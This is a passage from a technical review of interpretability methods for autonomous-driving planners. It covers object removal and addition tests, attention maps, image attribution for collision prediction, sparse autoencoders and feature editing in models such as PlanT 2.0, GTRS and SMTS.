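|---|---|
| None | 95.30 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 |
| Map | 94.55 |
| Current speed | 88.61 |
| BEV features | 51.66 |
| Traffic lights | 49.74 |
| Target point | 32.64 |
| Detailed route | 20.64 |

The researchers conclude that the obstacle list is insignificant for planning. But the bird's-eye-view (BEV) features also contain information about obstacles, so the model could probably avoid obstacles without the list. The list did not fully make up for missing BEV features, since masking parts of them made collisions more likely even when the list was available. Measuring how much the planner depends on obstacle information overall would require removing both sources at once.

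DriveInsight receives its route in two overlapping forms, a detailed line and a target point further ahead. In another experiment, editing just one of these had little effect on where the car went, but editing both redirected it, even towards the edge of the road. Yet setting either one to zero had ruined the driving score. The result of a removal test therefore also depends on what replaces the missing input.

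### Adding objects to an empty scene

*Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo, 2026) deals with redundant causes by adding objects instead of removing them. It starts with an empty road, adds one object and measures how much the plan changes. In its example, a car at a T-junction is waiting to turn left while two other cars approach. Removing either approaching car makes no difference, because the waiting car still has to wait for the other. But adding either one to an otherwise empty junction forces the waiting car to stop, so this method identifies both as relevant.

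Adding objects one at a time has the opposite weakness, because it misses effects that require two objects together. Suppose two vans are parked on opposite sides of a narrow street. A car can get past either van alone, but it can't fit between them. The planned distances might look like this:

| Objects in the scene | Two cars at a junction | Two vans in a narrow street |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 m | 15 m |
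| Only the first | 0 m | 15 m |
| Only the second | 0 m | 15 m |
| Both | 0 m | 0 m |

At the junction, removing one car from the full scene changes nothing, but adding one to the empty scene makes the self-driving car stop. In the narrow street, removing either van lets the self-driving car through, while adding just one van to the empty scene has no effect. Lusvarghi and colleagues leave such interactions between objects to future work.

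Using both methods would identify the causes in these two examples but could still miss some in larger scenes. Testing every combination takes 4 runs for two objects and 32,768 for fifteen, about the average number of objects in a CVAA image. Removing objects in groups, such as all the vehicles blocking the lane, takes fewer runs.

Lusvarghi and colleagues tested their method only on Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, and sent the object positions directly to its planning software. With a camera-based model, researchers would have to erase every road user from the images or render an empty scene, which makes artefacts more likely.

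Comparing a planned collision with the model's plan for an empty road would still be useful. If the two paths are the same, the model probably isn't responding to the obstacle, unless the effects of several objects cancel out. If the model plans to go more slowly than on an empty road, but removing only the obstacle changes nothing, another object may be hiding the obstacle's effect.

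## Do attention maps and image attribution show what a plan depends on?

An attention map takes much less computation than a removal test, because the planner computes its attention weights anyway. A single run gives a weight for every object or patch of the image, while removing fifteen objects one at a time takes fifteen more runs. The weights are at best a rough guide to what the plan depends on, since they are low for some objects that change the plan and high for many that don't. Researchers still often draw them as a heat map and treat the bright areas as the reasons for the plan.

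### What an attention weight measures

An attention step gives each object a score for how well it matches the token that is collecting information. It then converts the scores to weights:

weight of object *i* = exp(score of *i*) / Σ exp(score of *j*)

The contents that these weights mix come from a separate calculation, so a high weight doesn't guarantee that the object adds anything important.

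A toy planner has one attention step. Each object's content is a single number, and the sum of these numbers, weighted by attention, sets the braking in metres per second squared. With all three objects below, the car brakes at 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 = 2 m/s².

| Object | Weight | Content | Braking without the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.6 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Crossing cyclist | 0.1 | 8 | 1.33 |
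| Parked van | 0.3 | 0 | 2.86 |

The car ahead has the largest weight, but removing it changes nothing. The cyclist has the smallest weight, and removing it cuts the braking by a third. When an object disappears, the other weights grow until they sum to 1 again, so the effect of removing an object with weight *w* is:

change = *w* / (1 − *w*) × (weighted average content − the object's content)

The car's content equals the average, so removing it has no effect. The van contributes no braking itself, but removing it gives the other two objects more weight.

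Real planners have many attention steps. PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight sets of weights each, so every pair of tokens has 64 weights. After the first layer, each object's token also contains information about other objects, so a high weight on a truck in a later layer may bring in information about the cyclist next to it. Because the weights always sum to 1, something gets a high share even when nothing in the scene matters.

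### PlanT's attention finds the car to brake for

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from *PlanT*, the predecessor of PlanT 2.0. Renz, Chitta and colleagues (2022) added up each vehicle's attention weights across all layers and heads (the parallel sets of weights within a layer). They then had a rule-based expert drive in the CARLA simulator while it could see only the vehicle with the highest total.

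The expert kept 96.8 per cent of its normal driving score when it could see only the vehicle with PlanT's highest attention weight. It kept 82.8 per cent when a second planner, PlanCNN, chose the vehicle by a removal test, and 29.1 per cent when it could see only the nearest vehicle. PlanT often gave its highest weight to the right vehicle even when others were closer. In one merge, for example, that vehicle was a car approaching from behind. In one failure, though, PlanT gave its highest weight to an irrelevant vehicle close behind it.

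This experiment shows that PlanT's attention usually singles out the vehicle that a careful driver would brake for. As Lusvarghi and Gozalvez point out, the experiment doesn't measure whether PlanT's own plan depends on that vehicle, because the expert was driving. PlanT had learned from that expert. The comparison with PlanCNN doesn't show that attention is better than removal, because the two scores come from different planners.

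Researchers had doubts about attention before PlanT. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite Kim and Canny (2017), who found that the attention maps of driving models often highlighted parts of the image with no objects. They also cite Jain and Wallace (2019), who found that inputs with large attention weights in language models don't always have a large influence on the output. Researchers still use attention to measure where a model looks. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models What to See and Where to Look* (2026) compares two driving models by how much attention falls inside object boxes, relative to the area of the boxes.

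### Attention compared with removal

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested attention directly by comparing it with their removal test on PlanT 2.0, in the same set of more than 80,000 scenes. In the removal test, an object counts as relevant if removing it changes the planned speed by more than 2.0 metres per second or the path by more than 1.5 metres. A slow van that the planner changes lanes to pass can therefore be relevant even if removing it hardly changes the planned speed.

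For the attention score, they used only the weights from output tokens that control the car, which are two for speed and twenty for steering. They combined these weights in three ways:

- "Last" averages the weights in the final layer.
- "Sum" adds up the weights from all layers and heads, as Renz and colleagues did.
- "Rollout" multiplies weights from layer to layer to follow information through the network. If an object passes to another token with a weight of 0.5, and that token passes to the output with a weight of 0.4, this route counts as 0.2. Rollout also allows for the part of each token that skips the attention step.

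The method then ranks the objects by score, divides each score by the next one down, and looks for the first ratio above a threshold. It selects the objects ranked above that drop as the ones that stand out. For scores of 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12, the ratios are 1.5, 1.33 and 1.25. With a threshold of 1.1, the method selects only the first object, and with a threshold of 2 it selects none.

"Last" performed worst at every threshold, although it is a common choice. "Rollout" was more often right about the objects it selected, while "Sum" found more of the relevant ones. These are the results for "Sum", with recall at a threshold of 1.1 and precision at 2, where each was highest:

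| Scene | Recall, one relevant object | Recall, two relevant objects | Precision, one object selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-lane, straight | 98.3% | no such scenes | 27.9% |
| Multi-lane, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single-lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Multi-lane, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention selected, and precision is the share of selected objects that were relevant. When attention selected two objects, precision was slightly lower still, between 18.5 and 49.4 per cent.

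Attention tends to select the vehicle directly ahead. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that the planner learned this from PDM-Lite, the driving program it was trained to imitate, which sets its speed by the vehicle in front. Selecting that vehicle works well on a single-lane straight road, where hardly anything else could affect the plan. But a vehicle pulling away has little effect on the plan, so selecting such vehicles may explain much of the low precision. In one intersection scene, attention selected a car ahead that was already leaving the junction and missed another that was crossing the planned path.

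The recall of about 48 per cent is less poor than it looks, because the threshold of 1.1 limits how many objects the method selects. It selects only one whenever the top score is more than 10 per cent above the second, and if two objects are relevant, recall then can't exceed 50 per cent. Recall would be about 48 per cent if attention nearly always picked one of the two and the cut-off dropped the other. A fairer test of the ranking would be how often both relevant objects were in the top two.

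Some of the low precision also comes from how it is measured. Precision includes scenes where no object was relevant, so anything selected there counts as an error. The removal test also misses effects below its noise floor, and it misses objects whose effect is duplicated by another object, like either of the two cars at the T-junction. How much each of these contributes is unknown. But even if some of the objects counted as errors did affect the plan, someone looking at a heat map can't tell which ones.

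The two PlanT studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Renz and colleagues' expert depends on only one vehicle at a time, and attention identified the single relevant object in 85 to 98 per cent of cases. Attention is much less informative when several objects matter or none do.

### Attention on camera images

PlanT and PlanT 2.0 receive a list of objects, so each attention weight belongs to a known vehicle. In a camera-based model, the weights may belong to image patches, and some of the patches with the highest weights show nothing that could affect driving.

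*Discrete-WAM* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, describes a planner with consistently high attention on the sky. To test whether the sky mattered, the researchers covered the top third of the front image. The average path error rose only from 0.770 to 0.772 metres. They suggest that the sky acts as an attention sink, a place where the network puts attention weight that isn't needed elsewhere.

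However, the same experiment also included the opposite edit, which left only the top third of the front image, and the error was still just 0.780 metres. By this measure, the road hardly mattered either, probably because the side cameras and the car's own motion were enough to predict most of the recorded paths. The result is consistent with an attention sink, but an error that barely changes when the road is removed can't show that the sky is unimportant.

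A better test is to change the parts with high attention and measure how far the plan itself moves. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports this for a planner that divides the camera images into a grid of cells. The researchers replaced the features of selected cells with the average for the same camera:

| Cells replaced | Average movement of the plan |
|---|---|
| The 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| A random 5% | 0.066 m |
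| The 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |

In this planner, attention was a good guide to which parts of the image mattered. This may be partly because the planner has only three layers, all reading from the same fixed grid, so the weights link each cell directly to the plan. In PlanT 2.0, by contrast, information moves between objects before it reaches the plan. But the test covered only twelve scenes and replaced many cells at once, so it doesn't show whether attention can identify which of two cars matters more to the plan.

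In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models*, Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen (2026) left the image unchanged and raised the attention scores of the patches that showed a vehicle ahead. They used Alpamayo-R1, from the same family as Alpamayo-1.5. Their largest increase was 4, which multiplies the ratio of those patches' attention to the rest by e⁴, or about 55, so patches with 2 per cent of the attention would then have 53 per cent.

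Making this change in the last eight of 36 layers moved the planned path by 17 centimetres on average over 50 rendered lane-change scenes. In a test on five scenes, changing all the layers moved it by 68 centimetres, and changing only the first eight moved it by 2 centimetres. The weights therefore affect the plan, mostly through the later layers. But when the path moved sideways, it tended to move towards the vehicle, so more attention to an obstacle may not make a planner keep further away from it.

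Nagendra Prasad and colleagues didn't try boosting attention to other patches, such as empty road, so they don't claim that the effect depends on the vehicle. *VLA-Trace* (2026) describes a test that instead blocks attention by setting chosen weights to zero, then checks whether the model's actions change. Like removing an object, this test measures an effect on the model's actions, which reading the weights does not.

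### Attribution by hiding parts of the image

Image attribution hides parts of the camera images, reruns the planner and gives each part a share of the responsibility for the plan. It doesn't need attention weights. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops a version for planners with six cameras and tests it on UniAD, GenAD and BridgeAD, a planner that also uses its own earlier predictions and plans.

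Their method divides each image into small regions along visible edges, then looks for a set of regions that explains the planned path. A good set should be sufficient, so that the plan stays nearly the same when only these regions remain visible. It should also be necessary, so that the plan changes a lot when these regions disappear. Each set *S* gets two scores:

sufficiency = −(distance between the original plan and the plan from *S* alone)

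necessity = distance between the original plan and the plan without *S*

The overall score is a weighted sum of the two. Here is an invented example with equal weights:

| Regions in the set | Plan moves if only these remain | Plan moves if these disappear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car and the lane in front of it | 0.5 m | 4.0 m | 3.5 |
| Building beside the road | 4.5 m | 0.1 m | −4.4 |

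Using both scores helps when more than one cause is enough to produce the plan. If either of two red lights would make the car stop, a test that removes one at a time misses both. With both scores, the first light gets credit because it is sufficient by itself, and the second gets credit because hiding both lights changes the plan.

The search starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever region raises the score the most. Each region's attribution is how much it raises the score. Trying every region at every step would take too long, so the method first ranks groups of neighbouring regions, then ranks the regions within each group while keeping the higher-ranked groups in the set. With 300 regions, a full search would need 300 + 299 + … + 1, or 45,150 comparisons. With 30 groups of ten, the grouped search would need 465 comparisons to rank the groups and 1,650 to rank the regions within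 them.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the coarse-to-fine search took between a fifth and about a quarter as long as a full search, but still about 3 minutes per scene for GenAD and 21 minutes for UniAD. To check the rankings, they revealed or hid regions in order of attribution and measured how quickly the plan recovered or broke down. The coarse-to-fine rankings did better than those from RISE, a method that hides regions at random, and somewhat worse than those from a full search. This check uses the same masking as the method, so it can't show whether the plan changed because content was missing or because the planner wasn't trained on images with parts blanked out.

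### From attribution maps to collision warnings

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the shape of an attribution map can predict a bad plan. They reasoned that a planner relying on one small area could go wrong if something covered or altered that area. They turned each map into shares that sum to 1 and calculated three statistics:

- Entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each pixel's share over all six cameras. An even spread over a million pixels gives 13.8, and an even spread over a thousand gives 6.9.
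- Spatial variance measures how far the attribution in each image lies from its centre.
- The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the cameras share the attribution. It is 0 if all six have equal shares and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

They fitted simple models that combine the three statistics to predict collisions and ADE on the nuScenes validation set. This was an open-loop test, so a collision means that the car's outline would overlap an annotated object at any point of the plan. The results for collisions, as AUROC, were:

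| Predictors | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three attribution statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| The same, on held-out scenes | 0.763 | 0.782 | 0.779 |
| Number and layout of visible objects | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Ego speed alone | 0.590 | 0.509 | 0.648 |
| Ten further controls, including ego speed | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Ten further controls and attribution | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |

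They fitted the models on 80 per cent of the scenes and tested them on the rest, averaging over 20 random splits. The AUROC stayed at about 0.77, so the result isn't due to overfitting. It also doesn't depend entirely on their search method, since maps from RISE gave AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

The statistics predicted ADE less well, with a rank correlation of about 0.30 for each planner. When Yang and colleagues flagged the 10 per cent of held-out plans with the highest predicted error, they caught 40 to 42 per cent of the plans whose actual error was in the worst tenth. Random flagging would catch 10 per cent of them.

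### Is concentrated attribution a sign of danger?

These results show that the shape of an attribution map carries information about risk. They don't show that concentrated attribution makes a plan dangerous, or even that dangerous plans have more concentrated maps. The published tables reverse a statistic's sign where necessary so that a higher value always means more risk, and they don't give the original directions. The paper's closing discussion says that both "spatially diffuse" and concentrated reliance can accompany risk, so the relationship for at least one statistic may be the opposite of what the researchers expected.

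Concentration can also be a good sign. A plan to brake for a stopped car should depend heavily on that car, and hiding it should change the plan. None of the three statistics depends on what the highlighted pixels show, so a map centred on the stopped car can score the same as one centred on a billboard.

Turning the attributions into shares creates another problem, because it discards their size. Suppose two regions have attributions of 2 and 1 for one planner, and 0.02 and 0.01 for another. Both planners get shares of two-thirds and one-third, although the second barely uses its cameras. The shares could therefore be the same for a planner that relies mostly on its ego status and one that relies on camera images. Relying mostly on ego status is one of the main suspected causes of collisions with detected objects.

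Yang and colleagues compared attribution with only one part of ego status, the car's current speed, and not with its acceleration, steering or past motion. For UniAD, speed alone predicted ADE better than the three attribution statistics did, with a correlation of 0.40 against 0.30. Combining attribution with all ten controls raised the correlation to 0.48, so attribution added something that speed did not. Attribution predicted collisions better than speed did for all three planners.

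The GenAD comparison is less convincing than it looks. The ten controls together had an AUROC of 0.477, which is worse than guessing, while ego speed, one of the ten, had 0.648 alone. Adding predictors shouldn't lower the AUROC of a properly working model that much, so the combined model was probably a poor fit. The same may be true for ADE on BridgeAD, where the ten controls together had a correlation of 0.07 and one of them alone had 0.16. Attribution may therefore have been compared with a weaker baseline than the controls could have provided.

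They made no comparison with the planned trajectory, deliberately leaving out its length, sideways movement and curvature because they considered these too close to the outcomes they wanted to predict. That makes sense for testing whether attribution merely reflects the layout of the scene, but anyone designing a warning system needs to know what attribution adds to the plan itself, which is available immediately and without extra computation.

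For example, a plan to drive 30 metres has more chances to hit something than a plan to stay still, and its ADE can be larger. It may also depend on different parts of the image because it goes further, so plan length could account for some of the link between attribution and risk. Adding length and curvature to the controls would show how much of the 0.77 is left for attribution to explain.

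## Can a plan be traced to individual features inside the network?

Researchers can link some features inside a driving network to the scores and paths it produces, but they haven't yet traced a collision all the way from a detected object to the planned path. Image attribution can show that a plan depends on the pixels of a stopped car, but not whether the network treated those pixels as a stopped car, a moving car or a hint that a traffic light is near. To find out, researchers have to examine the latent features between the image and the plan.

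### Why single neurons mix meanings

A neuron here is one of the numbers in a layer's output. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, rather than only to a car ahead or only to a red light. The usual explanation is that a network needs more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap.

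Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs three features:

| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | +1.0 | 0 |
| Red light | −0.5 | +0.87 |
| Left turn | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The first neuron's value falls for both a red light and a left turn, so distinguishing them takes both neurons' values, and works as long as few features are active at once. If the values are 2 and 0, the simplest explanation is a car ahead with strength 2. But a car with strength 3, plus a red light and a left turn with strength 1 each, would give the same values.

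A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to find the simpler explanation. It has a dictionary of features, each with its own direction. For each set of neuron values *x*, an encoder computes a strength for every feature, and the top-k rule keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the neuron values from the features that remain:

*z* = top-k(encoder(*x*))

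reconstruction = Σ *zᵢ* × *dᵢ*

loss = average of ‖*x* − reconstruction‖²

Here *zᵢ* is the strength of feature *i* and *dᵢ* is its direction. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions while the driving network stays frozen. In the example above, setting *k* to 1 rules out the explanation with three features.

SAEs are trained to reconstruct their input accurately, not to produce features that make sense to people. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. On real networks, SAEs with partly random features scored almost as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A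 readable feature that changes the output is therefore weak evidence unless researchers compare it with random features.

### Finding the features behind a score

Motzkus and Bernhard applied SAEs to GTRS and iPad, which both score candidate paths and choose the best one. They placed the SAE directly before the scoring module, where the model has a separate vector for each candidate. This vector combines information about the scene and the path, so its features can affect the score directly. However, if an obstacle is missing from the vector, the SAE can't show where the network lost it.

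Some models have no single point that all the relevant information passes through. When Panda and colleagues erased objects from Alpamayo 1's images, the last token before the path generator hardly changed in about 17 per cent of cases, yet the path error in those cases changed more than usual. They conclude that the object's influence bypassed the token, and say that their tools can't identify which computations caused the change.

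For GTRS, Motzkus and Bernhard tried several dictionary sizes. These are the results for their top-k SAEs, with EPDMS on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Features in dictionary | Active at once | Variance explained | EPDMS with SAE inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

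Without an SAE, GTRS scored 0.524. The small reconstruction errors therefore changed which paths the model chose, sometimes for the better. Motzkus and Bernhard continued with the 256-feature version, whose individual features most closely matched the car's speed, acceleration and route command. They suspected that larger versions would memorise particular drives.

The researchers named each feature by looking at the scenes where it was most active. They also grouped features that tended to be active together. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other road users, and a third to straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

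An active feature doesn't necessarily affect the chosen path's score, so they also used relevance propagation. This method starts with the score and divides it among the features in proportion to their contributions:

relevance of feature *i* = (contribution of *i* / sum of all contributions) × score

Suppose a driving model gives the path straight ahead a score of 0.8. A "car ahead" feature contributes 3, left-turn markings contribute −1, and everything else contributes 2. Dividing the score in proportion to these contributions gives relevances of 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4. To see which pixels matter to the "car ahead" feature, researchers keep its 0.6, set the other relevances to zero and continue the calculation back to the image.

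In one real scene, two features highlighted the same car at different moments. Another feature, for yellow road markings at left turns, was strongly active but had negative relevance because the chosen path went straight. The image maps are less reliable than the feature scores. In GTRS, the image network's structure produces high relevance near the centre of the picture, which can hide a feature's real source.

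### Patching features

Activation patching changes a feature and reruns the later layers, whereas relevance divides up a score the model has already computed. In the standard form, described in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as a road with and without a stopped car, and copy an internal value from one run into the other. If copying a value from the run with the car makes the model brake on the empty road, that value carries information that matters for braking.

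If a model samples its paths, the edited and unedited runs need the same random seed, as in removal tests. Nagendra Prasad and colleagues found that unedited runs of Alpamayo-R1 with different seeds differed by 3.23 metres on average in three test scenes, about 30 times the effect of their attention edit in the same scenes.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every value tested. Attribution patching is a faster estimate that covers all features at once:

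estimated effect = gradient of the output × (feature's value − its average value)

If a feature has a value of 3 and an average of 1, and the output rises by 0.05 for each unit of the feature, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × 0.05 = 0.10. The estimate assumes the output changes linearly with the feature. It can be badly wrong when a score is close to its maximum, because small changes in the feature barely affect the score there, while a large change might lower it sharply.

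Motzkus and Bernhard used both methods, first ranking the features by attribution patching, then setting each of the top candidates to its average value to measure the actual change. They kept only the strongest links to form a circuit, a map of which features affect which scoring heads. GTRS suits this method because it has a separate head for each part of the driving score. However, the circuit can't include any feature that attribution patching ranked too low.

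### What the "car ahead" features do

The "car ahead" features affected all of GTRS's scoring heads, not only those for collisions. The effect on progress makes sense because a car in front limits how far the self-driving car can go. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the car in front also helps the self-driving car stay on the road by showing a safe route.

These results were for each scene's highest-scoring path, which normally avoids the car ahead. For forward paths likely to hit that car, the same features had a much stronger effect on the heads for at-fault collisions and time to collision. GTRS therefore had information about the car ahead in the right place and used it more when a collision was likely. This is evidence against the idea that planners generally ignore the vehicles they detect, at least for a model trained to predict collisions. But the model could still reject these candidate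 paths, so the result doesn't explain why it sometimes chooses a path that collides.

One "car ahead" feature, neuron 58, also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, because a close car ahead often means a junction or traffic light is nearby. If so, the model is using a shortcut that could fail when a car has stopped for another reason. But the feature may also respond partly to the junction itself. To help distinguish the two explanations, researchers could add a car to a road with no junction or light and check both the feature and the traffic-light score.

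In iPad, removing the rear camera image didn't change the features at all, and the researchers found no measurable gradient from the model's prediction to that camera. A car approaching from behind could be visible in the rear image and still have no effect on the plan. NAVSIM may encourage models to ignore the rear camera, since its collision score counts only collisions that are the self-driving car's fault. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that other models trained on NAVSIM data do the same.

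### Removing three features from GTRS

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve GTRS without retraining it. They chose neuron 177 because it had a negative influence on several scoring heads, and neurons 59 and 71 because they were closely correlated with it and also influenced several heads. They set all three to zero and ran the model on the NAVSIM evaluation data:

| Score | SAE unchanged | Three features removed |
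|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The edited model also beat the original GTRS, which has no SAE and scored 0.524. The shortfall in the collision score fell by about two-thirds, from 0.082 to 0.028, but progress fell by 16 per cent.

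The edit may have repaired a fault, made the car more cautious, or both. A car that travels a shorter path has fewer chances to hit something or leave the road, so lower progress could explain part of every improvement. Motzkus and Bernhard describe the new behaviour as more conservative, though their examples also show the edited model staying in its lane where the original didn't. It's also hard to identify any fault the edit repaired, because they chose neuron 177 for its effect on the scores and not for a known meaning.

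A fair comparison would make the unedited model equally cautious, for example by changing its score weights (as in FlowR2A) until its progress also fell to 0.538. If the edited model still had fewer collisions, caution alone couldn't explain the improvement.

Motzkus and Bernhard may have chosen the three neurons on the same data they used to measure the improvement, since they don't report a separate set of scenes for choosing them. They also don't report the effect of removing three other neurons. Inserting the largest SAE without removing any features had already raised the score from 0.524 to 0.552. The size of the real improvement is therefore uncertain until someone repeats the edit on new scenes and compares it with removing random features.

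### Features in a one-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues studied a planner they built, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS). It receives one front-camera image, four seconds of the car's past motion and a route command. The model combines all three into a single token of 384 numbers, from which it produces 50 candidate paths. A scorer predicts each path's average displacement error (ADE) and chooses the path with the lowest.

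Their SAE had 384 features, with 24 active at a time. The researchers linked features that tended to be active in the same scenes and found four main clusters, which corresponded to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster recovered the route command (straight, left or right) with 98.3 per cent accuracy.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because the SAE recovered a route command that the researchers had fed into the same token a few layers earlier. Speed, which separated the two straight-driving clusters, was also an input. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight driving, 92.9 per cent for left turns and 86.4 per cent for right turns. These figures imply that 78 to 89 per cent of the scenes were straight driving, so always guessing "straight" would have been right at least 78 per cent of the time.

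To measure how much the features depended on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with every combination of three route commands and two motion histories, one stopped and one moving. They then divided the variation in the features among the inputs:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command | 26.1% |
| Motion history | 24.0% |
| Command and history together | 16.9% |
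| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

The last row covers cases where the image changes the effect of another input. For example, a junction could make the difference between a "left" and a "straight" command much larger. In total, the image was involved in about a third of the variation, and the rest came from the command and motion history alone. This fits the evidence that planners rely heavily on ego status. The exact shares depend on the test, because it included unnatural combinations such as a left-turn command on a road with no left turn. The shares also describe variation in the features rather than in the planned path.

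### Image edits and steering

In one of the scenes that Gagvani and colleagues edited, changing a green light to red strongly affected a few features and changed the plan from driving forward to stopping. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. In a third, adding a clearly visible stop sign barely changed the plan. None of the edits involved vehicles, so they don't show how SMTS represents a stopped car.

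The researchers then increased a single feature and left the rest unchanged. If a feature becomes more active when a light turns red, increasing it directly should make the car brake. The direction of the effect matched in 61 per cent of cases, only slightly more often than chance, and the correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172.

Some features had consistent effects. Increasing feature 137 strengthened braking in every test scene, by 0.7 standard deviations on average, but its name would not have suggested this because it belonged to the cluster for fast straight driving. Across 270 features, the natural correlation with braking had the same sign as the effect of increasing the feature in only 56.7 per cent of cases. Naming a feature after the scenes where it is active is therefore a poor way to predict its effect on the plan.

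Researchers had already steered related models. *Words in Motion* (2024) used internal directions for properties such as speed to control models that forecast road users' movements, and found that SAEs made the models respond more linearly to steering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) steered robots using internal directions for speed and direction of movement.

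Gagvani and colleagues also tested whether the SAE features could help SMTS choose better paths. They trained a small adapter to correct the scorer's predictions and compared it with two controls:

| Input to the adapter | Reduction in ADE | Average rank of chosen path (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | none | 16.7 |
| Original 384 numbers | 2.74% | 16.2 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 2.86% | 16.1 |
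| SAE features | 3.44% | 15.6 |

Most of the improvement came from simply adding an adapter. The SAE adapter reduced the original error of 1.40 metres by about 4.8 centimetres, only 1 centimetre more than the adapter that used the original numbers. The researchers used the same validation data to decide when to stop training and to report the results, which may make all three adapters look slightly better than they are. A lower ADE also doesn't show that the chosen paths are safer.

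### Editing what the network represents about another vehicle

A more direct test is to change what the network represents about another vehicle and see whether the plan adapts. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* for three driving and forecasting models that receive the positions of road users instead of camera images. They trained probes to read each vehicle's future position from the network, then used the probes' weights to alter the network's features for one vehicle, for example to make it appear about to cross the self-driving car's path.

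The self-driving car's plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning and 40 of 64 for a forecasting model. Correcting a wrong forecast often improved the plan in the cases that tested this, which suggests that a better internal forecast could prevent some collisions. But Jeon and colleagues read the plan from the network with another probe, using a coarse grid of 64 cells, and didn't drive the car along it. The models also had the correct current positions, so the experiment doesn't cover detecting objects in images.

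### Has anyone traced a collision from start to finish?

A complete trace of a collision with a detected object would have several steps:

1. Check that the perception head had reported the object when the model made the plan.
2. Find a feature that responds to the object and stops responding when the object is erased.
3. Change that feature by a realistic amount and measure how the plan changes.
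4. Repeat the test at successive layers to find where the information stops affecting the plan or starts to produce the wrong response.

Neither Motzkus and Bernhard nor Gagvani and colleagues traced a crash into a detected obstacle back to individual features. Motzkus and Bernhard studied how GTRS scores candidate paths and how removing features affects its average score, but they didn't follow a particular crash. Gagvani and colleagues tested SMTS only in open loop, and SMTS has no perception head that reports objects.

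Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, came closer by starting with 16 plans from the world-action models SimWAM and DriveLaW-Act that caused at-fault collisions with vehicles in NAVSIM. Their SAE variant groups four directions into a block, so one block can represent several properties of the same kind of object. They used labelled images to find blocks that responded to cars or roads, then searched for edits to these blocks that would prevent each collision.

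Each edit was tested in three runs with different random noise. In 11 of the 16 cases, the edit prevented the at-fault collision every time, but the car also passed all the other driving checks every time in only six of those 11. Most of the other five cases came from DriveLaW-Act, where edits reliably prevented six of eight collisions but the car passed all the checks in only two of those six cases.

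In one SimWAM case, the plan hit a box truck. Tao and colleagues edited a block that responds to the rear of cars, which made the car arrive about half a second later and avoid the truck with almost no sideways movement. Edits in three random directions within the same block didn't prevent the collision, and restoring the original values brought the collision back. The researchers suggest that information about vehicles had too little influence on the timing of the original plan.

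A simpler explanation is that the edit just slows the car down. The researchers had fitted the direction on another scene specifically to slow the car without moving it sideways. The edit was also about ten times as large as the layer's original activations, and it still worked when they applied it outside the part of the image that showed the truck. The tests with random directions show that the choice of direction mattered, but not that the original plan failed because the model underused information about the truck.

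Tao and colleagues took all 16 cases from the data they had used to train their dictionaries, kept the edits that worked best, and presented the results as case studies. The edits show where changing the network can prevent a collision, which may not be where the original error arose.

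## Can the network's internal state warn that a plan will end in a collision?

A planner's internal features can predict many of its bad plans, but in the most direct test so far, they didn't measurably improve a prediction based on the car's speed and planned path. A warning system only needs a pattern that is more common before failures than at other times. It doesn't have to trace a collision to one feature, which was the aim of the experiments above.

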